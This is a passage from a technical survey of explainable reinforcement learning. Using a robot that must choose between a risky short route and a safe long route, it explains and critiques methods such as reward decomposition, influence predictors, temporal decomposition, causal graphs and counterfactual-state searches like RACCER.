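Seeing a fall is also not enough to estimate the short route's value. One fall in 14 rollouts gives an average return of 6.88, which is more than the other route's 6.56. There is a 20% chance of seeing at most one fall in 14 rollouts, which would make the short route look better on average. Estimating the risk of falling to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 246 rollouts. A program can run that many in the background, but that is too many to expect a person to watch.

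### Likely, best and worst continuations

In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023) show the range of outcomes with only three futures: a likely one, the best and the worst. They prove that finding the exact best and worst futures is computationally hard (W[1]-hard), so they train additional policies to approximate them.

These policies control the environment. Given the agent's state and action, a hostile policy picks the possible outcome that is worst for the agent in the long run, and a favourable policy picks the best one. For the likely future, the program takes the most probable outcome at each step. After training, producing a future takes time proportional to its length.

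In one test, Saulières and colleagues used Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. They compared each hostile future with 10,000 random runs. On a small map, none of the random runs was worse than the hostile future. On a larger map, the hostile future was at least as bad as 83% of the random runs on average, and in a task with four drones in gusty wind, it was at least as bad as 94%. The hostile futures did worst when they started from states that the agent had rarely visited in training. On a map where the agent could avoid every hole, the hostile policy learned nothing because it could not make the agent fall, which is good evidence that the agent was safe.

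At the junction, the robot arrives safely in both the likely and best futures of the short route, and falls in the worst one. The user would see the danger without watching 14 rollouts. But the three futures don't show how often the robot falls, and they would look the same if the risk were 0.1% instead of 20%. An explanation would also need to give the probability.

The method also explains only what may follow from the agent's own policy. Explaining a foil that lasts several steps would require training hostile and favourable policies for the foil too. Saulières and colleagues did not test whether the three futures help people understand an agent.

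### New luck or the same luck

Suppose the robot takes the short route one day and falls. Someone may ask what usually happens on the long route, or whether the robot would have arrived safely that day if it had taken the long route. A program can answer the first question by sampling new runs of the long route, in which random events can turn out differently. To answer the second, it has to replay that day with the same random events and change only the action.

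Two papers from November 2026 study models that make such replays, called counterfactual world models. Both papers are about learning and control, not explanation. A counterfactual model receives what really happened, as well as the current state and an action, and predicts how a different action would have changed what happened. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary world model to generating something new, and a counterfactual one to editing something that exists.

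The test used a browser game where a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. The obstacles appear at random, whatever the dinosaur does. To predict what would have happened if a dinosaur that stood still had jumped instead, an ordinary model has to generate new obstacles, while a counterfactual model can copy the ones that appeared and change only the dinosaur. The error in the obstacles was 2.34 for the counterfactual model and 9.57 for the ordinary one.

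Kim, Abbasov and colleagues prove that a counterfactual model can be easier to learn than an ordinary one when random events are complex or affect the outcome much more than the action does. An ordinary model has to learn how likely each random event is, but a counterfactual model can take the event from the recording. In their experiments with simple decision problems, the counterfactual model's advantage grew with the amount of randomness. By the same reasoning, an ordinary model should be easier to learn when chance plays a small part, or when the action changes most of what follows, leaving little of the recording to copy.

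The proof assumes that the data contain pairs of outcomes in which the random events are the same and only the state or action differs. A simulator can supply such pairs, but ordinary recordings cannot. For the dinosaur game, the researchers instead trained an ordinary model and ran its image generator backwards to recover the randomness behind each recorded frame.

A replay may also lack necessary information. If the robot took the long route, its recording doesn't show whether it would have slipped on the stairs that day, so keeping the same luck still leaves the chance of a fall at 20%.

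*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves a deeper difficulty: recordings can show how often each action leads to each outcome, but not how the outcome of one action relates to the outcome another would have had in the same situation. Its model, designed for robot arms, infers hidden properties such as an object's mass and friction from one push, then keeps them fixed while it predicts the result of another. The paper presents the theory and a plan for experiments, but no experimental results.

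For example, suppose both of the robot's routes have a 20% risk of a fall. In one building, a wet floor makes both routes dangerous on the same days. In another, the two routes are never dangerous on the same day. The robot takes only one route a day, so its recordings from the two buildings could look identical. But if the robot fell on the short route, taking the long route would have prevented the fall only in the second building.

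This matters more for explanation than for learning. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues show that their training method gives correct results on average with any causal model that fits the environment's probabilities. But an explanation of one particular fall can't rely on an average, and two models that fit the recordings equally well can give opposite answers about it.

A replay of one day does not explain why the robot chose the long route. The robot had to choose before it knew whether it would slip, so it based its choice on the whole range of possible outcomes. On four days out of five, a replay would show the robot arriving safely and sooner by the short route.

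A program can still compare two actions fairly while varying the luck, by drawing new random conditions for each pair of rollouts and running both actions under them. Yang and colleagues show that if the two actions' returns have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, this pairing multiplies the number of rollouts needed by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to a tenth. At the junction, pairing doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed because the long route always has the same return. Pairing would help if a wet floor could slow the robot down on either route.

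## Comparing the futures and naming the difference

To explain the robot's choice by comparing two simulated futures, a program has to find the difference that influenced it and give that difference a name that a person will recognise. The robot's routes differ in their length, their turns and the rooms they pass through, and most of these differences had nothing to do with its choice.

The agent chooses actions by their expected reward, so comparing the rewards in its alternative futures is an obvious way to explain a choice. Of the methods in Saulières' survey that explain an action by its expected outcomes, 10 present those outcomes as rewards and 16 as future states.

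### Splitting the Q-value by kind of reward

Designers often build a reward by adding up several kinds. In a racing game, for example, an agent might swerve to get closer to the finish or to avoid the penalty for a crash. The agent normally receives only the total. Reward decomposition gives it each kind separately, and it learns a Q-value for each one. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), who introduced the method as a form of explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, define the parts so that they add up to the ordinary Q-value:

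Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c stands for one kind of reward, and the sum covers all of them. To compare two actions, a program subtracts the foil's parts from those of the fact:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, fact) − Q_c(s, foil)

For a robot that stays on whichever route it starts, the comparison at the junction looks like this:

| Kind of reward | Long route | Short route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0 | −1.80 | 1.80 |
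| Goal | 6.56 | 6.48 | 0.08 |
| Total | 6.56 | 4.68 | 1.88 |

Falls account for nearly all of the gap. The difference for the goal is small because the short route reaches it sooner but only four times in five, and these two effects almost cancel out.

Two kinds of reward are easy to read, but the reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. The program adds up everything that counts against the chosen action, then picks the fewest advantages that together outweigh it. It also picks the fewest disadvantages that show why all of those advantages were necessary. Suppose the robot is also penalized for using battery power, and the extra steps on the long route add a penalty of 0.50. Avoiding falls is worth 1.80, which alone outweighs the penalty. The explanation would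 give avoiding falls as the advantage and battery use as the disadvantage, and leave out the 0.08.

Without the battery penalty, the long route is better on both counts. Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both lists are then empty, because the action has no disadvantages to outweigh. A user who saw only the short version would learn that the long route is better in every respect, but would not be told about the stairs.

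### The parts must describe the same plan

The agent learns each part much as it learns an ordinary Q-value. After each step, it moves Q_c(s, a) towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward of that kind and s′ is the next state. What the part means depends on the choice of a′. In an older method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), a′ is the best action for that one kind of reward. In the method that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend, drQ, it is the action with the highest total, which is the one the agent would really take.

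HRA can combine parts of incompatible plans. After one step along the short route, HRA's estimate for falls is 0, based on the robot turning back, and its estimate for the goal is 6.48, based on the robot continuing past the stairs. The total is therefore 6.48, but the robot can't do both. Its best option after that first step is to turn back, which makes the step worth 5.31.

Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the consequences in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. An HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until the run ended. Moving up would have collected the treasure but ended the run. The agent estimated the value of bumping into the wall separately for each reward, as if it could still fetch the gold afterward in one estimate and the treasure in the other. The drQ agent learned the best policy, and its estimates for each type of reward came very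 close to the true values. They also prove that drQ's estimates converge to the correct values for agents that store their Q-values in a table.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) still used HRA for explanations, after checking in a highway simulation that agents learned roughly as well with it as without it. The check is evidence that HRA didn't harm the driving, but not that the explanations were accurate, since an HRA agent can perform well while its parts misdescribe what it will do.

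Even correct parts can fail to answer the question. Like the Q-value, the drQ parts are computed for a robot that is forced to take one step along the short route and then turns back. The resulting Q-value of 5.31 consists entirely of goal reward, as does the gap of 1.25 between it and the long route's 6.56. The explanation would therefore be that the short route delays the robot's arrival. The 1.80 from falls appears only if the program decomposes the return of a foil policy that stays on the short route.

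The method has revealed faults that the total Q-value would have hidden. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues expected an agent's choices near the ground to depend mainly on avoiding a crash. Instead, the choices depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as a penalty for high speed. Another agent predicted large positive values from rewards that could only be negative, and the researchers traced the error to the algorithm that adjusted its network.

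### A predictor for each source of reward

Reward decomposition changes how the agent itself learns. Alabdulkarim and colleagues wanted to leave the agent alone, so their method, Experiential Explanations, trains separate models beside it. Each of these influence predictors covers one source of reward, such as the stairs or the goal, and learns the following quantity:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

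The vertical bars turn a penalty into a positive number, so U_c measures how strongly a source bears on a state and action, but not whether the source is good or bad. That information comes from a text label that the designer attaches to the reward, such as "fall down stairs".

During training, the agent acts and learns as usual. The program copies each of the agent's steps into a separate memory for each predictor. If the step's reward came from that predictor's source, the program stores the reward's absolute value, and otherwise it stores 0. The predictors learn from these memories and do not affect the agent's actions.

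### Why influence is not a share of the Q-value

Like the maximum in HRA, the maximum in this formula selects the action that leads most strongly to the source, even if the agent would choose a different one. For a penalty, this is the action that leads most surely to the penalty, so the stairs predictor estimates what would happen to a robot that was trying to fall.

Suppose the robot can turn round anywhere, and each pass by the stairs carries a 20% risk of a fall. A robot that was trying to fall would walk back and forth past the stairs until it did. Just before a pass, the influence U satisfies

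U = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.9 × U

which gives 7.14. The junction is one step further away, so the influence of the stairs on the first step of the short route is 0.9 × 7.14 = 6.43. The long route also gets some influence, because the robot could take one step along it, return to the junction and then head for the stairs. That comes to 0.9² × 6.43 = 5.21.

| First step | Falls' share of the return | Stairs influence, discount 0.9 | Stairs influence, discount 0.5 |
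|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −1.80 | 6.43 | 1.67 |
| Long route | 0 | 5.21 | 0.42 |

The shares in the table are for a robot that stays on its route. A robot on the long route never passes the stairs, so falls contribute nothing to its return, but the stairs still have considerable influence on that route.

The last column matters because Alabdulkarim and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5 for the predictors in their first experiment, while the agent's was 0.99. A lower discount factor makes influence fade faster with distance, so the dangerous route stands out more. But it also means the predictors and the agent use different time scales, which is another reason not to read influence as part of the Q-value.

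Influence is best understood as a measure of how strong a source is and how easily the robot could reach it. It can therefore be high for a danger that the robot never meets when it follows its policy. A robot that rolls safely past an open staircase would still get a high stairs influence if it could turn and drive down the steps.

This objection applies less to the second experiment, which used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. There, the 15 predictors estimated values from the agent's own runs, using its own discount factor. These values should be much closer to true shares, and their signed sum did stay close to the agent's value. The predictor for the agent's health also kept the sign of its rewards, because health can go up or down.

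### From two trajectories to a sentence

To answer a user who asks about another action, the program works as follows:

1. It simulates the agent's own run to the end, then a second run that begins with the user's action or sequence of actions.
2. At every state in each run, it looks up each predictor's highest value over all possible actions.
3. It averages these values over the run, which gives one number for each source and run.
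4. It compares the two runs, drops any source with similar averages, and puts the rest into a sentence template.

With a discount factor of 0.9, and a simulated short route on which the robot happens to arrive safely, the averages are:

| Source | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 5.27 | 6.90 |
| Goal | 8.19 | 7.92 |

The two routes have similar averages for the goal, so the program could leave the goal out of the explanation. The template would then produce something like "If the robot takes the short route, it will pass through regions influenced by the stairs; the long route feels safer." The word "feels" comes from the template and does not describe anything in the agent.

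The comparison picks out the stairs even though the robot did not fall in the simulated run. It also picks them out if the program forces just one step along the short route and the robot then turns back, but the figures are then 5.70 and 5.27, which might be too close for the program to mention.

With averaging, extra safe steps lower a danger's average influence even though the risk is the same. For example, if the short route continued for another 20 safe steps after the stairs, its average stairs influence would fall.

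For Crafter, where many sources of reward matter in turn, Alabdulkarim and colleagues use a more local comparison, which covers the action in question and the five steps after it. At each state, the program finds the most influential source, which produces one list for the agent's action and another for the user's. If the lists are the same, it instead uses the three sources with the highest averages in each segment. The researchers first put all the predictors on a common scale, because finding a diamond earned 50 while other achievements earned at most 1.

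In one example, the agent needs wood and can get it from a sparse forest or a dense one. According to the explanation, the sparse forest leads to building a table, making a stone pickaxe and collecting stone, while the dense forest would bring concerns about a wooden pickaxe, health and zombies. The user might not otherwise know about the zombies, which the agent had met in training. The explanation also reads somewhat like a plan, because a source's influence rises as the agent approaches an achievement and drops once the agent has it. In the researchers' studies, people who read these explanations predicted the agent's behaviour better than people who received none.

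### When the rewards arrive

Neither method so far shows when the agent expects its rewards. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52, which look like two similar prospects. Split by time step, they are clearly different:

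- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The drone flies down because the coins arrive sooner.

Temporal Reward Decomposition replaces the network's single Q-value with a list of the next N expected rewards and one final entry for everything later. The entries add up to the Q-value. The network trains towards a target list whose first entry is the reward just received. The other entries come from the network's list for the next state, discounted and moved one place along, with the last two merged. Nobody has to name the kinds of reward. For long tasks, each entry can cover several steps, which saves space but makes the timing less precise.

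In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing immediately with doing nothing. The forecast reward came earlier with firing than with waiting, and the two forecasts were the same after that. This suggests that the agent would fire soon anyway, so the choice affected only the timing. A user who saw only the gap in Q-values could not tell this delay from a lasting loss of reward.

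A forecast by time alone does not reveal what a reward is for, and a bonus and a penalty on the same step can cancel out. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split the future by time and by kind of outcome together. The outcome can be a reward or the chance of an event, such as a fall on step 2. The forecast for h steps ahead builds on the forecast for h − 1 steps ahead from the next state, and it assumes that the agent's own policy chooses the actions in between. At the junction, the discounted rewards would be:

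| Route and outcome | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, falls | −1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route, goal | 0 | 6.48 | 0 |
| Long route, goal | 0 | 0 | 6.56 |

As with one-step Q-values, the short-route rows require a foil policy that stays on that route.

The forecast must stop after some number of steps, H. If every outcome lies between −1 and 1, later steps can change the value by at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) in either direction. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this limit is about 1.2 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The robot's routes end by step 5, so nothing is missing from its table.

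But readers can easily misread the table as a single run in which the robot loses a little on step 2 and then reaches the goal on step 3. No run includes both events, because a robot that falls never reaches the goal. Ruggeri and colleagues' forecasts average over all possible runs. This avoids relying on one lucky rollout, but the average at each step does not show which events exclude each other. A program could show the forecast beside one run that ends in a fall and one that doesn't.

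### Tracing causes through a graph

Some actions earn no reward themselves but make a later one possible. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player builds supply depots to support a larger army, which can destroy more of the enemy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) represents such chains of effects as a graph. Their graph for StarCraft II has nine variables, such as the numbers of workers and supply depots, and ends at the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. Each arrow shows that one variable affects another when the agent takes a particular action. People draw the arrows, and the program learns the size of each effect from the agent's experience during training.

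Suppose a user asks why the agent built supply depots instead of barracks. The program follows the arrows from each action to the rewards, then compares the present situation with one in which barracks would have been the best choice. The agent has one supply depot but would need three before it built barracks. The program therefore answers that the agent needs more supply depots to destroy more units and buildings. To keep such answers short, it mentions only the beginning and end of a chain of arrows.

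Madumal and colleagues checked the learned effects by using them to predict the agent's next action. The simplest version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 56.9% of the time for a two-legged walking robot, whose actions vary continuously. They acknowledged that having to supply the graph was a weakness. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) showed how to learn the graph's arrows from data and allowed continuous actions, though somebody must still divide the environment into variables.

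Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, point out that the statistical tests used to find the arrows become very slow as the number of variables grows. Their method works from recordings of a trained agent:

1. The agent plays many games, 200 in their computer tests. The program turns each state into variables that experts have chosen, such as the number of units of each type.
2. For every pair of variables, the program fits a model that predicts the change in one from the present value of the other, while taking the remaining variables into account.
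3. It estimates how the prediction changes if only the first variable increases. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign.

With 14 variables, this took half a second, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two older algorithms. The program can draw one graph for the agent's general strategy and another for a particular moment. In one moment from the strategy game MicroRTS, the graph linked the blue side's barracks to more blue ranged units, and those to fewer red heavy units. Later in the game, a ranged unit from the barracks destroyed a red heavy unit. The graph also linked blue heavy units to fewer red heavy units, but more weakly. When the researchers simulated building blue heavy units, one of them also destroyed a red heavy unit. The two runs support both links but can't show which effect is stronger.

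Zhang and colleagues tested the graphs with eight experienced strategy-game players, who predicted what would happen a few steps later. With the graphs for particular moments, they answered 8 of 8 questions correctly. Without them, they answered 4 of 8, although they could look back at earlier states and see Shapley scores for each feature. The researchers call this evidence exploratory because the group was too small for a proper statistical comparison. One player was confused by two types of unit that each reduced the other, until the experimenter explained that this represented a trade-off in production, and newcomers would probably need the same help.

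The graphs summarise behaviour in the recorded games but, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, do not reveal the agent's internal reasoning. If a robot always takes the long route, its recordings contain no falls, so the program has no data for drawing an arrow from the stairs to a fall. Madumal and colleagues' method could include that arrow because it learns during training, when the robot may still fall. Both methods can also go wrong if an important variable is missing. For example, several numbers may rise together only because the game has reached a certain stage, so Zhang and colleagues added the time elapsed in the game as a variable.

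### Adding an explanation to a trained agent

The methods differ in what people must supply and how much new training they need. This matters because many agents are already in use before anyone asks for an explanation.

| Method | What somebody must supply | How to add it to a trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Separate, named rewards | Retrain the agent, or split its reward code and simulate |
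| Influence predictors | Named reward sources, and a simulator or world model | Train predictors on saved or new experience |
| Temporal Reward Decomposition | The length of the forecast | Retrain the agent with a larger output |
| Temporal Policy Decomposition | The outcomes to forecast | Train a separate forecaster |
| Madumal and colleagues' graphs | Variables and arrows | Fit the effects to saved or new experience |
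| CausalXRL | Variables | Record the agent and fit the models |

TalkToAgent, the system by Kim and colleagues that turns typed questions into foils, can also decompose rewards without retraining. A language model reads the reward code and rewrites it to return each component separately. The program then simulates the future and divides the return by component and by time. This requires the original reward code and a simulator. A developer can check the new code by making sure the components add up to the original reward at every step. But as with any simulation, the result may not match the returns the agent learned to predict in training.

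Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents, using each old agent's decisions to guide the new one. Retraining took about seven hours on one graphics processor and ran about 10% slower than training an ordinary agent. The new agents scored about as well as the old ones or slightly better. In Space Invaders, the new agent scored 1,444 and the old one 1,324. However, the forecasts describe the new agent, and they would explain the old one only if both had learned to expect the same rewards.

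Influence predictors leave the policy unchanged, as do Ruggeri and colleagues' forecasts, so both avoid this problem. They still need experience of the foil, so someone might have to find the robot's old training records or send it past the stairs again, preferably in a simulator.

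## Asking what would have to be different in the world

A person who shares a building with the robot usually cannot retrain it, but may be able to dry the floor, move a box or put a gate across the stairs. A useful explanation for this person describes a counterfactual state, which is a state that differs from the real one and in which the agent would act differently.

At the junction, a short calculation gives the answer. If p is the chance of a fall, the short route is worth

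p × (−9) + (1 − p) × 8.1 = 8.1 − 17.1p

The long route is worth 6.56, so the robot takes the short route only if p, the risk of a fall, is below 9%. Even removing the penalty for a fall would not change its choice. A fall would still end the run, so the short route would be worth 0.8 × 8.1 = 6.48, slightly less than the long one.

The calculation assumes that the robot's Q-values reflect the new risk. They may not if the stairs have changed since training or if the robot's camera does not show the floor. Most agents have too many state variables for this calculation, so researchers generate counterfactual states or search for them.

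### Working backwards from the wanted action

Singh and colleagues generate the state with a reverse world model, which predicts what came before instead of what comes next. It works as follows:

1. The user names the action that they wanted.
2. The ordinary, forward world model predicts the state that this action would have led to.
3. The reverse world model takes that next state and the wanted action, and predicts an earlier state.
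4. The decoder turns the earlier state into a picture, which the user compares with what the agent really saw.

The reverse model trains alongside the forward model on the same recorded experience. For the reverse model, the program copies the recordings, removes the rewards, reverses the order, and pairs each image with the action that led to it.

The researchers tried this in a simulated kitchen where agents make coffee from a fictional recipe. They trained four agents, each in a fixed layout, so that it would handle any change poorly. Then they moved, blocked or removed an object. The reverse model's pictures showed what the agent expected to see. In a study with 70 participants, these pictures helped people identify what had changed.

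### Would the agent really choose that action?

Singh and colleagues interpret the earlier state as one in which the agent would have picked the wanted action, but their method never runs the policy in the generated state to check. The agent would not necessarily choose an action in a state just because that action leads to a certain result from there.

A perfectly accurate reverse model could even return the real state, because the forward model started from that state when it predicted the result of the wanted action. For the robot, the forward model would predict a position one step along the short route, near wet stairs. The obvious state before that is the junction with wet stairs, where the robot chose the long route.

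The method probably worked in the kitchen because the reverse model had seen only one layout and filled in that layout. The inference is also fairly safe there, since the agent had learned to make coffee in the same layout. If the agent had trained in many different kitchens, the model would have no single familiar layout to fill in.

Often several earlier states fit. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of an agent next to a wall, which may have just stepped there or may have bumped into the wall and stayed put. Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, a paper about learning rather than explanation, give a formula for how likely each earlier state is. Leaving out terms that are the same for every candidate, it is

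P(s | s′, a) ∝ d(s) × π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the earlier state, s′ is the next state and ∝ means "is proportional to". The three factors are how often the agent visits s, how likely it is to take action a there, and how likely that action is to lead to s′.

The middle factor partly supports Singh and colleagues, because it is larger for states in which the agent often takes the wanted action. But the reverse model's probabilities also depend on how often the agent visited each state. Suppose the robot's recordings contain 1,000 visits to the junction with wet stairs, where it tried the short route 100 times, and 50 visits with dry stairs, where it took that route every time. If the next state does not show whether the stairs are wet, the reverse model gives wet stairs a probability of 100/150, or 67%. The user would most likely see a picture of wet stairs, although the robot avoids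 the short route nine times out of ten when the stairs are wet.

### Checking by running the policy

A program can test the inference directly:

1. It draws several earlier states from the reverse model.
2. It recreates each one in a simulator. Without a simulator, it can feed the generated picture to the agent.
3. It runs the policy and records how often the agent takes the wanted action, then discards states in which this rarely happens.
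4. In each remaining state, it undoes the differences from the real state one at a time, to find out which of them matter.
5. It continues the run to see where the action leads.

DreamerV3's policy also depends on a summary of the past, so the program has to supply a plausible recent history as well as a picture.

Results from another method suggest that many generated states would fail this check. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) sorts an agent's recorded states by the action it took in them, then trains an image generator to redraw a state so that it resembles states where the agent took a different action. In one example from the video game Pacman, the agent does not take the shortest path to a pill. In the redrawn state, a ghost is gone and the agent takes that path, which suggests that it had been avoiding the ghost.

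When the researchers fed such states back to five agents, the agents took the wanted action in only 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for an earlier method. The agents normally receive four successive frames, but the researchers repeated the generated frame four times, so the lack of motion may explain some failures. Even so, a user who trusted every picture would often be wrong. Singh and colleagues did not measure this rate for reverse world models.

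### Searching for the nearest different decision

A search can include the check from the start by looking up the policy's action in every state it considers. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for agents whose states consist of separate variables, such as a taxi's row and column, its passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences between their numerical variables, plus 1 for each categorical variable that differs.

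The program starts from the real state and examines its neighbours at distance 1. If the agent takes the same action in a neighbour, the program goes on to that state's neighbours. The connected states with the same action form the robustness region, which shows how stable the decision is. The closest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. These results are exact for an agent that always takes the same action in the same state.

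For a well-trained taxi agent about to pick up a passenger, the robustness region had three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one square changed the action, as it should. When the taxi was driving south towards a passenger, the region had 125 states. A small region can also mean that the decision is fragile. In a simple navigation game, one region had two states, and moving the agent by one cell made it turn instead of going forward.

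The nearest counterfactual depends on how someone divides the state into variables. If one variable is the robot's risk of falling in whole percentage points, the short route becomes the better choice at 8%, a distance of 12 from the real state. If the variable is "wet" or "dry", the distance may be 1. The search also stops at any state that changes the action, so it might report one in which the robot waits. To answer a question about the short route, it would have to continue until it found a state in which the robot takes that route.

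Elashkin and Grumberg point out that an agent may be unable to get from the real state to the states they find. These states show the decision boundary, where the agent's choice switches from one action to another. That helps a developer look for faults, but it does not show a user how to reach a state where the agent would choose differently.

### States that the agent can reach

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticises existing methods for staying too close to those designed for classifiers. Two states can look almost the same and still be many moves apart, for example on opposite sides of a wall. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a counterfactual one. They score each sequence on three measures, all of which should be low:

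- Reachability, R, is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose all those actions itself, which the program estimates from the Q-values. Gajcin and Dusparic call this "fidelity", but it does not measure how far an explanation is true of the agent.
- Stochastic uncertainty, S, is 1 minus the probability that the agent takes the wanted action at the end of the sequence. The program estimates it by simulating the sequence ten times.

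The total score is a weighted sum, αR + βF + γS. To find a good sequence, the program builds a tree with the current state at its root:

1. It moves down the tree, at each state n choosing the action a with the highest value of V(n, a) + C√(ln N(n) / N(n, a)). V is the average quality of the states found through that action, and N counts visits. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and C sets how strongly.
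2. At the end of a branch, it tries every available action and adds the resulting states, including different random outcomes.
3. It scores the new states and updates the averages back up to the root.
4. After 300 rounds, it keeps only the states in which the agent takes the wanted action, and returns the one with the best score.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER on a slippery frozen lake and on a small grid where an agent has to shoot a dragon past trees and walls that can grow back. Every counterfactual RACCER returned led to the wanted action, because it had discarded the rest. GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals led to the wanted action 58% of the time in the dragon game and 46% on the lake, and they were almost never reachable within 20 actions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Huber and colleagues designed GANterfactual-RL for images.

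RACCER found no answer in 123 of 500 cases in the dragon game. In 80 of these, no answer existed because a well-trained agent would never take the wanted action. The other 43 were real failures.

For the robot, RACCER could return the state just past the stairs, where the robot continues along the short route because the goal is one step away. Reaching this state takes two actions and succeeds 80% of the time, so S is 0.2. Based on its Q-values, the robot has about a 7% probability of choosing both actions, so F is 0.93. The answer is correct, but it does not help a person who wants the robot to enter the short route in the first place.

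The actions in the tree are the agent's own, which suits a user who controls the agent's moves but not one who can only rearrange the building. A program could instead build the tree from things the user can do, such as moving a box or closing a gate, and run the policy after each one. Reachability would then measure the user's effort.

### A bike-sharing system

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) applied these methods to a larger problem, a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. An agent moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations to prevent shortages. Its state has 38 variables, including the number of bikes at each station, the weather and whether it is a holiday.

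The researchers compared GANterfactual-RL, the original RACCER and two faster versions of RACCER that replace tree search with an evolutionary algorithm. RACCER-Advance looks for what could change from now on, while RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps to find what should have happened differently. A manager might use RACCER-Advance to plan the next hour and RACCER-Rewind to review a morning that went badly.

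| Method | Time per explanation | Physically possible states | Variables changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 0.001 seconds | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

GANterfactual-RL was fast only after more than half a day of training, and some of the states it generated broke basic rules, such as a limit on how many bikes a station can hold. The RACCER methods avoid such states because they only consider states the simulator can produce.

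All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the 100 selected states, but this was an easier task than answering a user's question. The researchers accepted any change of action, so moving nine bikes instead of ten would count. Even the original RACCER changed 31% of the variables, about 12 of 38, which is a lot for a person to compare. Some variables, such as the weather, are also beyond anyone's control. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether the explanations are useful.

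### Changing the actions instead of the world

The insulin method in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* keeps the starting state and changes the agent's doses. It measures how far the new doses a′ are from the original doses a with the formula

D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

The small number δ prevents division by zero. Each change is measured relative to the original dose, so doubling a tiny dose counts about as much as doubling a large one.

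The program trains a new policy on the usual reward, with a penalty proportional to D subtracted at the end of each run. In one example, which covers an hour of treatment with a dose every three minutes, the return rose from 12.8 to 13.7 with a distance of 1.13, an average change of about 6% per dose. The new sequence also followed a rule to give 0.03 units whenever blood glucose was below 100 mg/dL. The program enforces such a rule by applying the prescribed dose itself in those states, and the policy learns which doses to give in the others.

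In one version of the game Lunar Lander, the method found a better sequence for 81% of the test runs. Running the original policy again found one for 61%, so the new method was not needed for much of this success. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) adds that a penalty at the end of a run gives the program little guidance in long tasks.

The result does not show what would make the agent choose those doses, so it cannot replace a counterfactual state when the user can change only the surroundings.

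### Changes that a user can make

Even a correct counterfactual state can be a poor guide to action. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual explanation tells people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. Changing one thing usually changes others. In their example, a bank rejects an applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved. If only the salary changed, it would have to rise to $100,000. But the applicant saves 30% of any extra income, and the bank counts savings too, so a salary of $85,000 would be enough.

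Side effects can also make a change fail. Suppose a user fits a barrier that cuts the robot's risk of falling to 5%, but the robot needs an extra step to get round it before it reaches the stairs. The short route is then worth

0.05 × 0.9² × (−10) + 0.95 × 0.9³ × 10 = 6.52

This is less than 6.56, so the robot still takes the long route, even though the risk is well below 9%. With the extra step, the risk would have to be below 4.7% for it to switch routes.

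For a robot with accurate Q-values, the possible changes compare as follows:

| Change | Route with the higher value | Use to a person who cannot retrain the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the risk of a fall below 9% without causing a delay | Short | Can dry the floor or fit a gate |
| Cut the risk to 5% but add a step | Long | Can do it, but it will not work |
| Make the long route four steps longer | Short | Can do it, but the robot may fall |
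| Start the robot beyond the stairs | Short | Only describes the decision boundary |
| Remove the penalty for falling | Long | None, and retraining would not help either |
| Lower the discount factor to 0.7 | Short | None, because it requires retraining |

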